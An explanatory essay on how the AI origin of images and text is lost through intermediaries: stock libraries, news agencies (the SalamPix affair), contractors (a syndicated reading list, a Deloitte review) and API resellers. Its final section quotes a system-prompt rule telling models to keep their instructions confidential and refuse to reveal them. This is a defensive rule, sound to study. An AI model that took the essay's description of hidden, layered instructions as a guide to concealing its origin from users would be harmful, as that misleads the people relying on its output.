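# Provenance Laundering Through Intermediaries and Accountability for AI Systems

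## What provenance laundering is

Provenance is the history of a work: what made it, who handled it and what they changed. Provenance laundering happens when something an AI system made passes through one or more intermediaries and people then accept it without knowing that it came from an AI. It can happen to a picture, a recording, an article or a translation. Intermediaries include stock libraries, photo agencies, design contractors and companies that resell access to AI models. They may only be doing ordinary business when it happens.

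### One picture and six parties

In a hypothetical case, a school-book publisher needs a photograph of a fishing harbour for a chapter on coastal towns. It ends up printing an AI-generated picture that somebody made by typing a sentence into a phone app.

The app sends the user's sentence to a model company through an API, an interface that lets one company's software use another company's model. The model company generates a picture of a harbour at dawn and sends it back. It knows that the picture is synthetic, because its servers made it, and which customer account paid, but not who typed the sentence or why. The app's developer knows the user's account, the wording of the request and which model the app called.

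The user is a part-time photographer who sells through a stock library. She knows she didn't take the picture, but she may not know whose model the app uses. She crops the picture, saves it as a new file and uploads it as "Fishing harbour at dawn, northern Portugal". She leaves the upload form's box for AI-generated work empty.

The library has her account history, which shows no trouble in six years, along with the title, the keywords and the empty box. A freelance designer with two hundred picture slots to fill finds the harbour picture by keyword and buys a licence. He knows the library's name and the licence number. The publisher's editor knows the designer, whose work has always been sound, and recognises the library in the credit line. The book goes to schools with a caption that places the nonexistent harbour in Portugal.

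Between them, the six parties hold every fact that a reader could want about the picture. The publisher holds almost none of them.

### Five kinds of record

Five kinds of record can carry an AI origin from one party to another:

- Metadata is information attached to a file about how the file came to be, and a party can sign it cryptographically so that later tampering shows.
- A watermark is a hidden signal in the pixels, sound or word choices of the work itself.
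- A fingerprint is a short code that software computes from a work and compares with a database of codes from known works.
- A log is a company's own list of what its system produced, when, and for which account.
- A supplier's statement, or attestation, is what one party tells the next about how the work came about, whether on an upload form, in a contract or in an email.

Metadata, watermarks and fingerprints are the main provenance technologies. Collomosse (2024) described them as three pillars with complementary strengths, and *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study, assesses all three for pictures, sound and video. Logs have a smaller role in current rules. According to *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026), a law firm's summary, companies that sign the European Union's code will usually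 need both signed metadata and a watermark, while fingerprinting or logging is optional.

Metadata and watermarks travel with the file, while fingerprints and logs stay in a database that other parties have to ask about. A supplier's statement reaches others only if people repeat it. In the harbour case, the photographer's new file may have lost any metadata that the model company attached. A watermark, if there was one, may still be in the pixels, but nobody looked for it. The log is on the server of a company that the publisher has never heard of.

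### The conditions

A case counts as provenance laundering when four things are true:

1. An AI system produced the work.
2. Someone upstream, meaning nearer to the model, knew this or could have known it.
3. At a handoff, the record of the AI origin disappeared or a different record took its place.
4. The next party relied on the supplier's standing instead.

*Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (Nemecek, He and colleagues, 2026) uses the term more narrowly, for watermarked AI-generated images that someone passes through a legitimate signing process without disclosing their origin.

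Reliance distinguishes provenance laundering from provenance loss. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey of a different problem, makes the same distinction for the memory of AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions in pursuit of a task. Provenance loss removes the information about where a stored item came from. Laundering occurs when the item then seems to carry more authority than its origin warrants, as when an agent stores a passing remark and later treats it as an established fact. Much the same distinction applies to pictures. If an editor receives a file with no history and marks it "origin unknown", its provenance is only lost, but if she files it under "photographs" because of who sent it, she has laundered it, probably without noticing. A rough test is whether she would have asked a stranger who sent the same picture where the harbour was. If so, she relied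 on the library's name instead of asking.

The requirement that someone knew, or could have known, excludes cases in which there was never anything to pass on. When a model runs on a company's servers, the company nearly always could have known. But when a model runs on somebody's own computer, the user may be the only person who knows, and Young and colleagues expect more and more content to come from local devices. "Could have known" should cover what an ordinary question to the previous party would have revealed, but not what a forensic laboratory might discover in a month.

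### Many hands and the accountability horizon

Nobody in the harbour story set out to mislead a schoolchild. The photographer may have wanted to mislead the library, probably to make a sale. Writers on responsibility call this the problem of "many hands". When many people contribute to an outcome, it may be impossible to hold any one of them responsible for it. Dennis Thompson used the phrase in 1980 about public officials. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied it to computing, where groups and organisations usually build the systems and often include components that others developed. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) returns to her analysis and finds that societies are just as exposed to the loss of accountability as before, with more at stake.

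Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, argue that the hands used to belong mostly to one organisation, or to one vendor that assembled a finished product. Now they often belong to separate companies that supply services to one another, and no single company controls the whole arrangement. The accountability horizon is their term for the point in the chain beyond which a given party cannot see. A party can generally know whom it deals with directly, and may know whom those parties deal with in turn, but it may know nothing beyond that.

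*AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar idea a mathematical form. It represents the supply chain as a graph, with an arrow from each component to anything built from it, and assumes that a component's owner can see only *m* steps back, so anything that happens among suppliers further away is hidden.

The harbour chain is a straight line of six parties. Suppose each can see *m* steps in both directions, and set *m* at two, the generous end of what Cobbe and her co-authors describe. The publisher can then see the designer and the library, but not the photographer, who is three steps back and is the nearest person certain that the picture is synthetic. The model company can see the app and perhaps the photographer, but not the library. In a line of *n* parties, someone can see the whole line only if *n* is at most 2*m* + 1, which is five when *m* is two. The harbour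 chain has six parties, so none of them can see both ends.

Even this overstates what they know, because they can see a party without knowing what it did. The publisher can see the library's name but not the empty box on the upload form. *Position is Power* (2025) describes a close parallel in chatbots, where each organisation in the chain can add standing instructions to the model but can see only its own. Real networks also have far more than six parties. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, extracted relationships among about 9,700 organisations from more than 13,000 public documents. Private deals do not appear in such documents, so such a map would miss something as small as a freelancer's licence for one picture.

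The problem of many hands, where several parties contribute to an outcome, is separate from the problem of the horizon, where no party can see what the others did. A committee in one room has only the first problem, because its members can see each other's work. A chain of suppliers can have both. For example, several suppliers may each help put a false entry for a harbour in a book, with none of them in a position to see what the others had done.

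### Whether laundering needs a launderer

There is a fair case for making intent part of the definition. In ordinary speech, laundering is deliberate, and the word implies wrongdoing. Librarians whose software dropped a metadata field while shrinking a picture will resent being grouped with fraudsters. A term that covers both may also be too broad to help anyone decide what to do.

There are two stronger reasons not to require intent. The reader of the school book is equally misinformed whatever the photographer intended, and in a long enough chain there may be no one person who has the intent. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) describes "evidential laundering" in chatbots' statements about their own consciousness. Training on human text produces the statements, and people then cite them as if they were independent evidence. One group collects the data, another curates transcripts, another asks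 the questions and another evaluates the answers, so there is no particular group to blame. If laundering required intent, a chain would not count as laundering once the work was divided finely enough.

Intent therefore matters for blame and remedy but is not part of the definition. In deliberate laundering, someone removes, withholds or replaces the record so that the next party will take the work for something else. The photographer does this if she leaves the box empty because she expects the library to reject AI pictures. In accidental loss, the record goes missing as a side effect of something else. Signed metadata is easily lost this way. *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (2025) points out that verification needs both the file and its signed block of statements, that separating the two is trivial, and that existing infrastructure cannot readily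 support the block. Accidental loss becomes laundering only if the next party accepts the supplier's reputation in place of the missing record.

Some conduct falls between the two. A library may provide a box and never check it, because checking costs money and the answers might be unwelcome. It has deliberately avoided finding out, though it has not planned a deception. The words "could have known" are meant to cover such cases.

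Accidental and deliberate loss of provenance have different remedies. Software that keeps metadata when an image is cropped will preserve an honest photographer's provenance record. It does little to stop a photographer who wants the record gone, since she has the file and can use different software.

### Forgery, disinformation and training data

Forgery creates a false record of a work's origin or names a false author. Futurism's *For Art's Sake*, which draws on reporting by the Financial Times, describes art owners who used AI-generated documents to "prove" where their pieces came from. The art may be genuine even when the paperwork is synthetic. *The New Art Forgers* (Geddes, 2025) describes a case of false authorship from 2023, when the artist Tomer Hanuka found 400 images in his distinctive style for sale under his name on a marketplace for digital tokens. Both cases depend on somebody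 making a false claim about the work's origin, whereas laundering can work by saying nothing about it. The two overlap when someone launders a work's provenance by replacing a true record with a forged one.

Disinformation is false or misleading material spread to deceive. Much of it needs no intermediary. DFRLab's *The evolving role of AI-generated media in shaping disinformation campaigns* (2025) describes how operators of fake accounts took profile pictures from a website that generated faces of people who do not exist. The operators showed the faces to the public directly, so the faces gained no credibility from a library or agency. Conversely, a laundered picture may deceive nobody about the world. If the designer had licensed a synthetic pattern of blue tiles to go behind a chapter heading, pupils would have learned nothing false about Portugal, although all four conditions might still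 hold. A propagandist who gets a synthetic picture into a newspaper through an agency is both spreading disinformation and laundering provenance.

Training-data laundering runs in the opposite direction. People's work goes into a model without permission, and the output looks like the model's own work. *Launder-Bench* (2026) studies a similar process in software, in which an AI agent reads source code, writes a description of how the program behaves, and then writes a new program. In the benchmark, the new program does not become independent if the original code is hidden from the agent after it extracts the description, because the description itself came from that code. A program that was not derived from the original counts as unrelated, however similar the two are in function. Likewise, whether a picture is AI output depends on its history, and its appearance is at best a clue to that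 history.

### How far the money comparison goes

Money laundering is usually divided into three stages. In placement, criminal cash enters the financial system. In layering, transfers between accounts and companies make the money harder to trace to the crime. In integration, the money returns to its owner as apparently legitimate wealth.

The harbour picture fits this scheme fairly well. The upload is placement, the licence and the layout are layering, and the printed page is integration. The comparison works best for the role of respectable institutions, because a transfer from a well-known firm and a credit line from a well-known library both lead the recipient to stop asking where the money or the picture came from.

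The comparison with money laundering fails at the starting point. Dirty money comes from a crime, and in most legal systems the core laundering offence requires a person to know or suspect that it does. Making and selling an AI picture of a harbour is normally lawful. The photographer could have fixed the problem by ticking a box, but a drug dealer has no such remedy for illegal cash.

A money launderer also arranges and pays for layering, because the owner wants the money back. Nobody in the harbour chain arranged the intermediaries between the model and the page. They were already there because licensing pictures is cheaper than sending a photographer to Portugal. Hopkins and colleagues regard the division of AI development among many firms as a sign of a healthy industry, and a policy that treated every extra link as suspicious would penalise much honest trade.

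Provenance laundering also differs from money laundering in that an investigator can sometimes undo it by examining the work alone. Euros are interchangeable, and a bank balance bears no physical trace of its previous owners. A picture, however, may keep a watermark through several changes of hands, and a fingerprint may match it to an earlier copy years later. Such tracing becomes harder when one model's output becomes another model's input. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) notes that these outputs lack characteristics that would tie them to a particular model provider.

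Finance offers a possible remedy. Banks must establish who their customers are, but Cobbe and colleagues found that AI services typically make few or no checks on customers' identities or intentions. They suggest "know your customer" rules as one way to extend the accountability horizon, though only by a step or two. In the harbour chain, such rules would extend the model company's horizon only as far as the photographer.

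### Three hard cases

The condition that an AI system produced the work is harder to apply when the work mixes human and AI material. Young and colleagues expect most media to become a blend of real and synthetic material. Under the European Commission's (2026) guidelines of 20 July on the AI Act's transparency rules, mixed content counts as synthetic if the AI's part goes beyond standard editing. *EU AI Act update*, a summary by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, describes standard editing as editing that does not change substance or meaning. The guidelines concern who must mark what, but the same test is a sensible one to use here.

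Suppose a photographer uses an AI tool to sharpen a slightly blurred photograph of a harbour and doesn't disclose it. If the tool only firms up edges that the camera recorded, the picture still shows what was in front of the lens, and her silence isn't provenance laundering. But if she uses the tool in the same way and the blurred name on a boat's hull comes out crisp and wrong, the AI has supplied a detail that could send a reader looking for a boat of that name. This second case meets all the conditions for laundering if the tool warned her that it might invent detail and a photo library then sells the picture as a plain photograph to a publisher who trusts the library. Meta has had to deal with the same difference of degree. Kaptur's *The Line We Haven't Drawn* reports that, after complaints about its AI label, the company kept the label in plain view on wholly synthetic images but moved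 it into a menu on lightly edited ones.

A human text that an AI has proofread is an easier case. SCL's *European Commission publishes guidelines on AI transparency obligations* lists spelling and grammar correction among the Commission's examples of standard editing, and an essay with corrected commas is still its writer's essay. Counting every use of software would also make AI labels useless to readers, because almost every text would carry one. Proofreading becomes a problem when the AI rewrites a paragraph and adds an example that the writer never thought of. There is no exact boundary, but a workable test is whether the AI contributed a claim, an example or a step in the argument that the next party will take for the writer's own. Some magazines may forbid AI tools, and a writer who had an AI check her commas would then be breaking a promise, which is a different wrong from laundering.

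In the last case, people rather than software drop the provenance information. An illustrator uses AI to make the pictures for a brochure and tells the design agency so in an email. The agency delivers the brochure without mentioning it, and the client, who has worked with the agency for years, publishes the pictures as hand-drawn. This is provenance laundering because the agency had been told that an AI made the pictures and did not tell the client, who relied on the agency. The illustrator did nothing wrong. The agency may have feared an argument about the price, or an account manager may never have opened the email. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes a general pattern in which members of a supply chain keep what they know about risks to themselves, most likely for reasons of commercial confidentiality, and the end user never learns of it.

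A definition of provenance laundering based on handoffs places responsibility on the agency rather than on the illustrator who used the AI. The client may have trouble tracing the problem to the agency, because the European Commission does not require AI providers to record or keep a full chain of provenance, and the record of who told whom is left to the people who disclosed the information. If a dispute arises, the best evidence may be an old email in the illustrator's sent folder.

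## How AI origin is lost at photo agencies, stock libraries and contractors

In early 2026, real files reached some of Europe's best-known newsrooms by much the same route as the hypothetical harbour picture. The United States and Israel were at war with Iran, where few photographers could work, and editors wanted pictures quickly. SalamPix, an Iranian agency, had pictures to offer.

### The SalamPix affair

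SalamPix supplied pictures to Abaca Press, an established French photo agency, which passed them on to agencies in other countries. In Germany, the news magazine Der Spiegel got them from dpa Picture Alliance, ddp and Imago, which had received them from Abaca. In the Netherlands, the broadcaster RTL Nieuws received them through ANP, the country's largest news agency, and used three of them on its website and in its app. *Fact check* (Baig and Kietzmann, 2026), written for the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle (DW), describes this route. DW had published SalamPix pictures itself. *Iranian propaganda images made with AI end up in major German media*, The Decoder's summary of Der Spiegel's findings, also names Die Zeit, the Süddeutsche Zeitung, Stern, Die Welt and several others among the outlets the pictures reached.

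The start of the chain is the least clear part. An Iranian photographer admitted feeding the agency's system pictures from a platform run by the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces with its own propaganda operation, without disclosing their source. Any editor would have wanted to know that source, whether or not AI was involved. It is unclear whether the photographer knew that some of the pictures were synthetic, though whoever generated them did. Abaca's chief executive, Jean-Michel Psaila, acknowledged that SalamPix had done sloppy work, but Abaca itself had brought SalamPix's pictures to the German market.

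The first warning came from a competitor, the Belgian news agency Belga, whose tip raised doubts about the SalamPix material, according to Paul Melcher, a photo-industry consultant who writes for Kaptur. ANP then examined the files' metadata and ran forensic checks. It found several signs that the pictures weren't authentic and blocked the supplier. It also removed about 1,000 pictures of Iran from its database and warned RTL Nieuws, which took down its three and published an explanation. The German agencies blocked SalamPix too. Many agencies sent customers "kill notices", which are instructions to withdraw a picture. DW removed every SalamPix picture it had used and added a correction to each article it changed, while Der Spiegel removed its pictures and promised an internal review.

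ANP suspected manipulation in only some of the 1,000 pictures but removed them all, which is sensible when the supplier is the problem. News outlets have reported forensic evidence on far fewer. Der Spiegel sent five pictures to Neuramancer, a German image forensics company, which classified three as likely AI-generated: an aerial view of an Iranian aircraft carrier, a portrait of Ali Khamenei with his son Mojtaba, and an embassy building in Niger. A fourth, of an explosion in Tehran, contained traces of the AI image tool Flux 2. Neuramancer found nothing suspicious in the fifth, of Iranian schoolgirls. Der Spiegel chose these five because they looked wrong, so the proportion flagged can't be applied to the rest of SalamPix's output.

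### Generated pictures and altered ones

Some of the SalamPix pictures appear to be wholly AI-generated, and others seem to be digitally altered photographs. An investigator may be able to find the original of an altered photograph and compare the two, but no original exists for a picture generated without a camera or scene. If somebody altered a photograph by hand in ordinary editing software, there was no AI origin to lose, and the deception is of an older kind. Melcher recalls that in 2008 the Revolutionary Guards got a doctored photograph, with an extra missile added to hide a misfire, through the news agency Agence France-Presse (AFP) and onto front pages around the world. The New York Times exposed it within a day.

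Real photographs edited with AI fall between authentic and generated images. AFP's *AI-enhanced images of real events distort view of US-Israel war on Iran* (2026) describes authentic pictures "enhanced" with AI in ways that subtly changed how viewers understood them. Some media outlets published one that showed a US pilot, who had parachuted from his jet, kneeling before a Kuwaiti man. The picture of the Tehran explosion may also belong in this group, since traces of Flux 2 would be consistent with either an edited photograph or a fully generated image.

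DW's own examples were easier to classify, at least once somebody had questioned them. In a street scene that supposedly showed the aftermath of a missile strike, the writing on a wall was in no known language, the walls and windows bulged, and a car and a bus matched no existing model. In another picture, a gunman wore two different shoes and was missing part of his hand. A picture editor could have found most of these errors by zooming in. Baig and Kietzmann also found AI errors in a SalamPix picture captioned as a protest in the city of Mahabad in November 2022. If the picture dates from then, SalamPix may have been sending out fakes for more than three years before the agencies blocked it. Such flaws are becoming rarer as image models improve, so zooming in will catch fewer fakes each year.

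### One check at the door

ANP handles around 60,000 pictures a day from 129 partner agencies. DW has received an average of 140,000 a day since the start of 2026. Spending thirty seconds on each picture would take ANP 500 hours a day, which would require more than sixty people on eight-hour shifts. DW would need almost 150 people.

According to Melcher, a photo agency checks a photographer or partner once, on admission to its network, and then treats everything from that source as verified. A second agency relies on the first, and a newspaper relies on the second. In theory, a fake must get past all of them.

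That theory assumes each party makes its own check. Suppose four parties each miss one fake in ten. If all four check the picture independently, one fake in 10,000 gets past them (0.1⁴). If only the first checks it and the other three trust the first, one fake in ten gets through. If the first party checked only the supplier, years ago, and that supplier now sends fakes, almost all of them get through. The newspaper sees the same four respectable names in all three cases, so it can't tell from them how many parties checked the picture.

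When several agencies offer the same picture, editors can also mistake this for several independent confirmations. Der Spiegel drew on three German agencies that all got their SalamPix pictures from Abaca, so an editor who found the aircraft carrier picture in all three databases would still have had only one source for it.

Melcher says the chain works for about 99.9% of pictures. He gives no source, and the number may be only a figure of speech. Taken literally, it would still mean sixty failures a day at ANP.

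Agencies have a stronger case than newsrooms for saying that they handle too many pictures to check. DW may receive 140,000 pictures a day, but it needs to examine only the ones it intends to publish, and RTL Nieuws published three. Newsrooms can answer that checking is part of what they pay agencies for, and German courts generally let publishers rely on recognised agencies. But BVPA, the German association of professional picture suppliers, says in *Vertrauen in visuelle Informationen sichern* (2026) that its members check a picture's origin, metadata and plausibility, while verification and the decision to publish remain a central task of the picture desk. It adds that nobody can guarantee that every picture is authentic, and that customers who want stricter checks must be ready to pay for them. The association is defending its members, but its point about payment is reasonable. A fake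 can be published even when the agency and the picture desk both follow their own rules, if each relies on the other to verify the picture.

A picture's origin can survive a long chain of intermediaries. After Khamenei's death, people online accused the Canadian broadcaster CBC of publishing an AI-generated picture. It came from the photographer Majid Asgaripour through the West Asia News Agency and Reuters, a route about as long as the one from SalamPix to Der Spiegel. According to AFP's *Canadian broadcaster did not publish AI-generated image after Khamenei’s death*, a CBC spokeswoman said that Reuters had confirmed the authenticity of the photo's metadata. AFP also found the picture in Reuters' library, and an account in the photographer's name with other Reuters photos of the mourners. CBC could defend the picture because Reuters still had a record of it and answered when asked.

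Melcher thinks responsibility should stay spread along the chain because every party then has a reason to check, and he opposes the letters in which some German magazines have reportedly asked agencies to accept full liability. SalamPix only weakly supports this view, since responsibility was already shared and a large part of the German press still published the pictures. His claim that the network corrected itself is better supported, although the correction came after publication and a tip.

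### Stock libraries and the empty box

News agencies try to keep AI pictures out, but stock libraries, which sell pictures for general illustration, often sell them. Adobe accepts AI-generated images, vector drawings and videos for its library, Adobe Stock, as long as contributors declare them by ticking "Created using generative AI tools", according to Adobe's *Submit generative AI content*. A second box covers wholly fictional people and property. Under Adobe's *Generative AI content guidelines*, the title and keywords must not imply that the picture shows an actual newsworthy event, and a contributor who breaks the rules may lose the picture or the account. Adobe introduced the ban on such titles after people used stock images to misrepresent a real conflict, according to DIYPhotography's *Adobe Stock sharpens rules over AI images illustrating real events*.

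Until June 2023, contributors had to put "generative AI" in the title or keywords and file the picture as an illustration, as well as tick a box to mark it as AI-generated. Hayward (2023), an Adobe employee, then told them they could leave the words out because customers now had a search filter and a visible label on the site. In a later post, Hayward said that contributors could submit photorealistic AI pictures as photos if they ticked the AI box. Both changes were reasonable, because "generative AI" makes a title ugly and a customer looking for a realistic picture of a harbour won't look under illustrations.

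But after the changes, disclosure depended heavily on the contributor ticking one box. The old rule didn't prevent lying either, since a dishonest contributor would have left the words "generative AI" out of the title. When a contributor was honest, though, those words might have followed the picture into a designer's folder and from there to an editor, whereas a label on the library's website helps only people who visit it.

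An empty box is also ambiguous, because it may mean that the contributor used no AI or just skipped the box. JIN-JIN (2026), a user of Adobe's forum, proposed in *Change the system from “check the box if the content is AI-generated”* that contributors should have to state for every upload whether they made the work with AI, partly with AI or without it. Contributors could still lie, but they could no longer forget to answer, and a false statement is easier to punish than an omission. At present, the rule about newsworthy titles mainly restricts contributors who tick the box, because someone who leaves it empty can give a synthetic image of an explosion any title they like until somebody notices.

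Bauernschmitt, a professor at the Hochschule Hannover who used to run a photo agency, took the sizes of the largest catalogues from the libraries' own websites on 9 March 2026. The table compares his figures for two of them with the holdings that twelve German agencies reported to him in a survey. Both sets of figures are from Bauernschmitt (2026), published in *Image Market*.

| Catalogue | Items | Labelled or reported as AI | Share |
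|---|---|---|---|
| Adobe Stock | 894.4 million | 432.5 million | 48.4% |
| Shutterstock | 542.9 million | 9.1 million | 1.7% |
| Twelve German agencies | 20.7 million | 3,050 | 0.015% |

An earlier count agrees with the Adobe share. PetaPixel's *Almost Half of the Images on Adobe Stock Are AI-Generated* (2025) reports that Robert Kneschke, who writes a blog about photo production, found over 300 million AI images on Adobe Stock in May 2025, almost half of the total. iStock's *Navigating the Risks of AI‑Generated Images in Stock Photo Libraries* gives an older and lower figure of about 225 million. The counter on Adobe's site is the better source because iStock competes with Adobe and advertises its own creative library as free of AI.

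All these figures count only declared AI content, so the real AI share of Adobe Stock is probably higher than 48%, but the counter can't show by how much. The unlabelled half also appears to have grown surprisingly fast. Kneschke's count implies that it held somewhat more than 300 million items in May 2025, and ten months later it held about 462 million. According to PetaPixel, photographers took twenty years to upload the first 300 million. The two counts may not cover the same kinds of file, which could explain much of the difference, and undeclared AI could explain some of it too.

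Even a low rate of non-declaration matters in a catalogue as large as Adobe Stock's. A customer who filters out AI pictures is left with the unlabelled half, which holds 462 million pictures. If, for illustration, contributors fail to declare 5% of their AI pictures, about 23 million of those 462 million are undeclared AI pictures, or roughly one in twenty. The designer in the harbour case, choosing two hundred pictures at random with the filter on, would license about ten of them.

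Contributors may mostly tell the truth about AI images. *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) studies a large, unnamed stock platform that began admitting AI images in December 2022. The platform requires disclosure and has tools to detect AI content, and contributors who return to sell again have something to lose by lying. Goldberg and Lam conclude that the labels reliably identify AI images. They also find that buyers don't shun those images. Total sales rose by 39% after the change, while sales of non-AI images fell substantially. If labelled images sell well, contributors have less reason to hide that they used AI.

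This is plausible for an established contributor who earns a good income from the platform. It is less so for a new one, and the number of active suppliers rose by 88% after the change. The temptation to hide an image's AI origin must also be greatest where declaring it would exclude the image. The platform forbids AI images in many markets because of brand names, and Adobe Stock does not allow news-like titles on declared AI images. Any undeclared AI images in the data would count as human work, so Goldberg and Lam may have underestimated how much human work AI displaced.

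According to iStock, Shutterstock doesn't let contributors upload AI images, but it adds to its library the images that customers generate with its own tool. Shutterstock doesn't need anyone to declare that those images are AI-generated, because it ran the software that made them. It still depends on contributors' honesty for everything else.

### A reading list and a government review

Written work from contractors often comes with even less information about its origin, perhaps only a byline or a firm's logo. In May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times and the Philadelphia Inquirer carried a summer supplement with a list of fifteen books, ten of which did not exist. The list credited real novelists, including Isabel Allende and Andy Weir, with invented titles and plots. Marco Buscaglia, a freelance writer, had compiled the list with the help of AI and told the news site 404 Media that he had failed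 to check the results. King Features, a syndication company owned by Hearst, distributed the supplement to the newspapers.

Buscaglia is the only person in the chain known to have been aware that AI was used. King Features said that he had not disclosed it and that the company had a strict policy against using AI. The Sun-Times said that its newsroom had neither produced nor approved the supplement. The newspaper relied on the syndicate, which relied on its policy. Nobody looked up the books, though doing so would have taken only a few minutes. King Features stopped working with Buscaglia. The Sun-Times removed the supplement from its digital edition and told subscribers that it would not charge them for the print edition that carried it. Readers complained to the Sun-Times because its name was on the newspaper they had bought.

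The other case involved a much larger contractor, the consulting firm Deloitte. Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations paid it about A$440,000 to review the department's system for penalising jobseekers who miss their obligations. The department published the report in July 2025. Christopher Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that it credited a law professor with a book he had never heard of, on a subject outside her field. That book and several other works in the references did not exist, and the report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

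In October the department published a corrected version, in which Deloitte disclosed that it had used a tool chain based on OpenAI's GPT-4o model. The department said the substance and recommendations had not changed. Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee.

Deloitte's staff knew how they had written the report. What the department knew is less clear, because according to the corrected version it held the licence for the tool and hosted it on its own cloud account. Some record of the AI's use may therefore have been on the department's servers, but that would have been little help to an official who received a finished document from a well-known firm and had no particular reason to look for one. Deloitte and the department both had a chance to check the references before publication, but an outside reader found the problem.

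Deloitte, unlike the freelancer, had a contract and a fee to refund. But both cases came to light because the AI had made things up, and known cases of laundering are disproportionately careless ones like these. If the AI had recommended fifteen real books and cited only real judgments, readers would probably have forgotten the reading list by autumn, and the review would still be on the department's website with no mention of GPT-4o.

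### What picture buyers report

Bauernschmitt's survey gives a rough idea of how often editors discover such mistakes. Its 534 respondents were 281 photographers, 21 picture agencies and 232 people who buy pictures for newspapers, magazines, advertising and public relations. Bauernschmitt asked the buyers whether they or their publication had ever unintentionally published AI-generated images or videos. In 2026, 23.6% said yes, up from 18.6% a year earlier.

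The 23.6% is 53 of the 225 buyers who answered the question, and about half of the buyers in the survey worked in journalism. Melcher cites it as the share of media outlets in a survey of 534 people, which makes it seem more reliable than it is. The year before, it was 42 of 226, or 18.6%. Even if both groups were random samples, the standard error of the difference would be √(0.236 × 0.764/225 + 0.186 × 0.814/226), or about 3.8 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval for the five-point rise would run from a fall of 2.5 points to a rise of 12.5. The samples weren't random, since trade associations invited people to take part and those who cared about the subject may have been more likely to reply.

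The word "ever" is also a problem because a publication that made one mistake in 2024 should answer yes in every later survey. The total can therefore grow even if mistakes become less frequent. Still, a real increase in mistakes would not be surprising, because the share of publications that use AI images on purpose rose from 44.1% to 66.8% between the two surveys, and a picture desk that handles more AI images has more chances to mix them up.

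The figure is probably too low because it relies on self-reports. People can report only the mistakes they discovered, and some may prefer not to mention those. The 0.015% figure for the German agencies, which Melcher uses to argue that agencies are the cleanest part of the chain, has the same limit because it counts only the pictures the agencies believed were AI-generated. The survey also doesn't show where the accidental pictures came from, so it can't show whether agencies, stock libraries or social media let in the most.

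The survey was funded by dpa and its subsidiary Picture Alliance, one of the agencies that had distributed SalamPix's pictures. Bauernschmitt closed it on 28 February 2026, days before the Dutch press reported that ANP had removed the pictures, so an editor who had published one of the fakes that month could have answered no in good faith.

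## How APIs and resellers hide which model produced an output

Deloitte eventually named the model behind its report for the Australian government, but few people who receive AI output learn which model produced it. Unlike a photo agency, which passes on a file that someone can examine, a company that resells access to a model passes on only an answer. The answer usually arrives within seconds, and several other companies may have handled the request on the way.

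### Five layers

A request to a model can pass through five layers. The developer trains the model, and a cloud host runs it on its servers. A routing service, also called a gateway, offers one connection to many companies' models. *SEAR* (2026), a proposal for evaluating and routing requests in such services, describes routers that choose a model for each request by weighing cost against quality. An application, such as the photographer's phone app, turns the model into a product with its own name and instructions. The last layer is the customer.

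One company may fill several layers. Cen and colleagues give the example of a cloud provider that also trains models and distributes applications. The chain can also be longer than five layers if one reseller buys from another, and setting up as a reseller takes little work. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied 17 unofficial services and found that 11 ran on open-source software that gives many companies' models a single request format and manages the resale of access. A programmer can switch to such a service by changing a web address in the code, without changing the model's name.

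### Who holds which record

The table shows what each layer can see in a typical arrangement. The company running a layer may not keep all of that information, because it may delete prompts after a few weeks or promise its business customers not to store them at all.

| Layer | Prompt | Output | Account | Payer | Model version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer running its own API | Full text on arrival | Original | Company calling the API | That company | Exact version |
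| Developer whose model a cloud host runs | Usually none | Usually none | Usually none | The host | Version it supplied |
| Cloud host | Full text on arrival | Original | Company calling the host | That company | Exact version, including any compression |
| Routing service | Before and after its own changes | Before and after its own changes | The application | The application's developer | Name its supplier gives |
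| Application | User's words and its own instructions | Before and after its own changes | The user | The user or an employer | Name it asked for |
| Customer | Own words | Final version only | Own | Own | Name on the screen, if any |

Suppose a customer wants to know which model wrote an answer. The application's developer has to find its record of the request and name the routing service. The routing service has to find its record and name the host, and the host has to look up which version it was running when it handled the request. If each of the three independently has the record and agrees to look for it in 80% of cases, the customer learns which model it was about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51).

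Starting with the company that hosts the model can be quicker. If the host stores outputs, it could search for the text and confirm the model without help from the companies between it and the customer. A watermark in the text, such as Claude's, might offer a similar shortcut. But the customer has to know which host to ask, and an exact search fails if the application rewrote the answer. The host also can't identify the person who asked, because its account records stop at the routing service. Identifying that person takes the cooperation of every company in between.

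### Unknown AI and unnamed AI

These layers can hide two facts from a customer. One is that an AI was involved at all. Someone who writes to a shop's help desk and gets a reply signed "Anna" may believe that a person named Anna wrote it. This is provenance laundering if the shop's software supplier knew that a model wrote the replies and the customer relied on the shop's claim that Anna did.

Intermediaries can also hide which AI produced an output. A solicitor may know that her firm's "Legal Assistant" is an AI but not which company's model it uses, or whose instructions the model follows. This isn't provenance laundering as defined earlier, because nobody has hidden the AI origin, though she too relies on a supplier's name in place of a record. Selling a model under another name is ordinary business. Supermarkets do the same with own-brand jam, but they can normally trace a bad jar to the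 factory, whereas the solicitor's firm may be unable to find out which model gave a bad answer.

A user who knew the model's name still would not know whose instructions shaped its answer. The model's developer and the company behind the application can each add hidden standing instructions, called system prompts. *Position is Power* explains that the developer's instructions are meant to take priority over the application's, which take priority over the user's requests. If an application's system prompt restricts the model to healthy recipes, a user who asks what to cook will get healthy recipes and no explanation. Asking the model about its instructions is unreliable, because some companies tell it to keep them secret. Microsoft's suggested wording for its Azure OpenAI customers instructs the model to decline such requests because its rules are "confidential and permanent".

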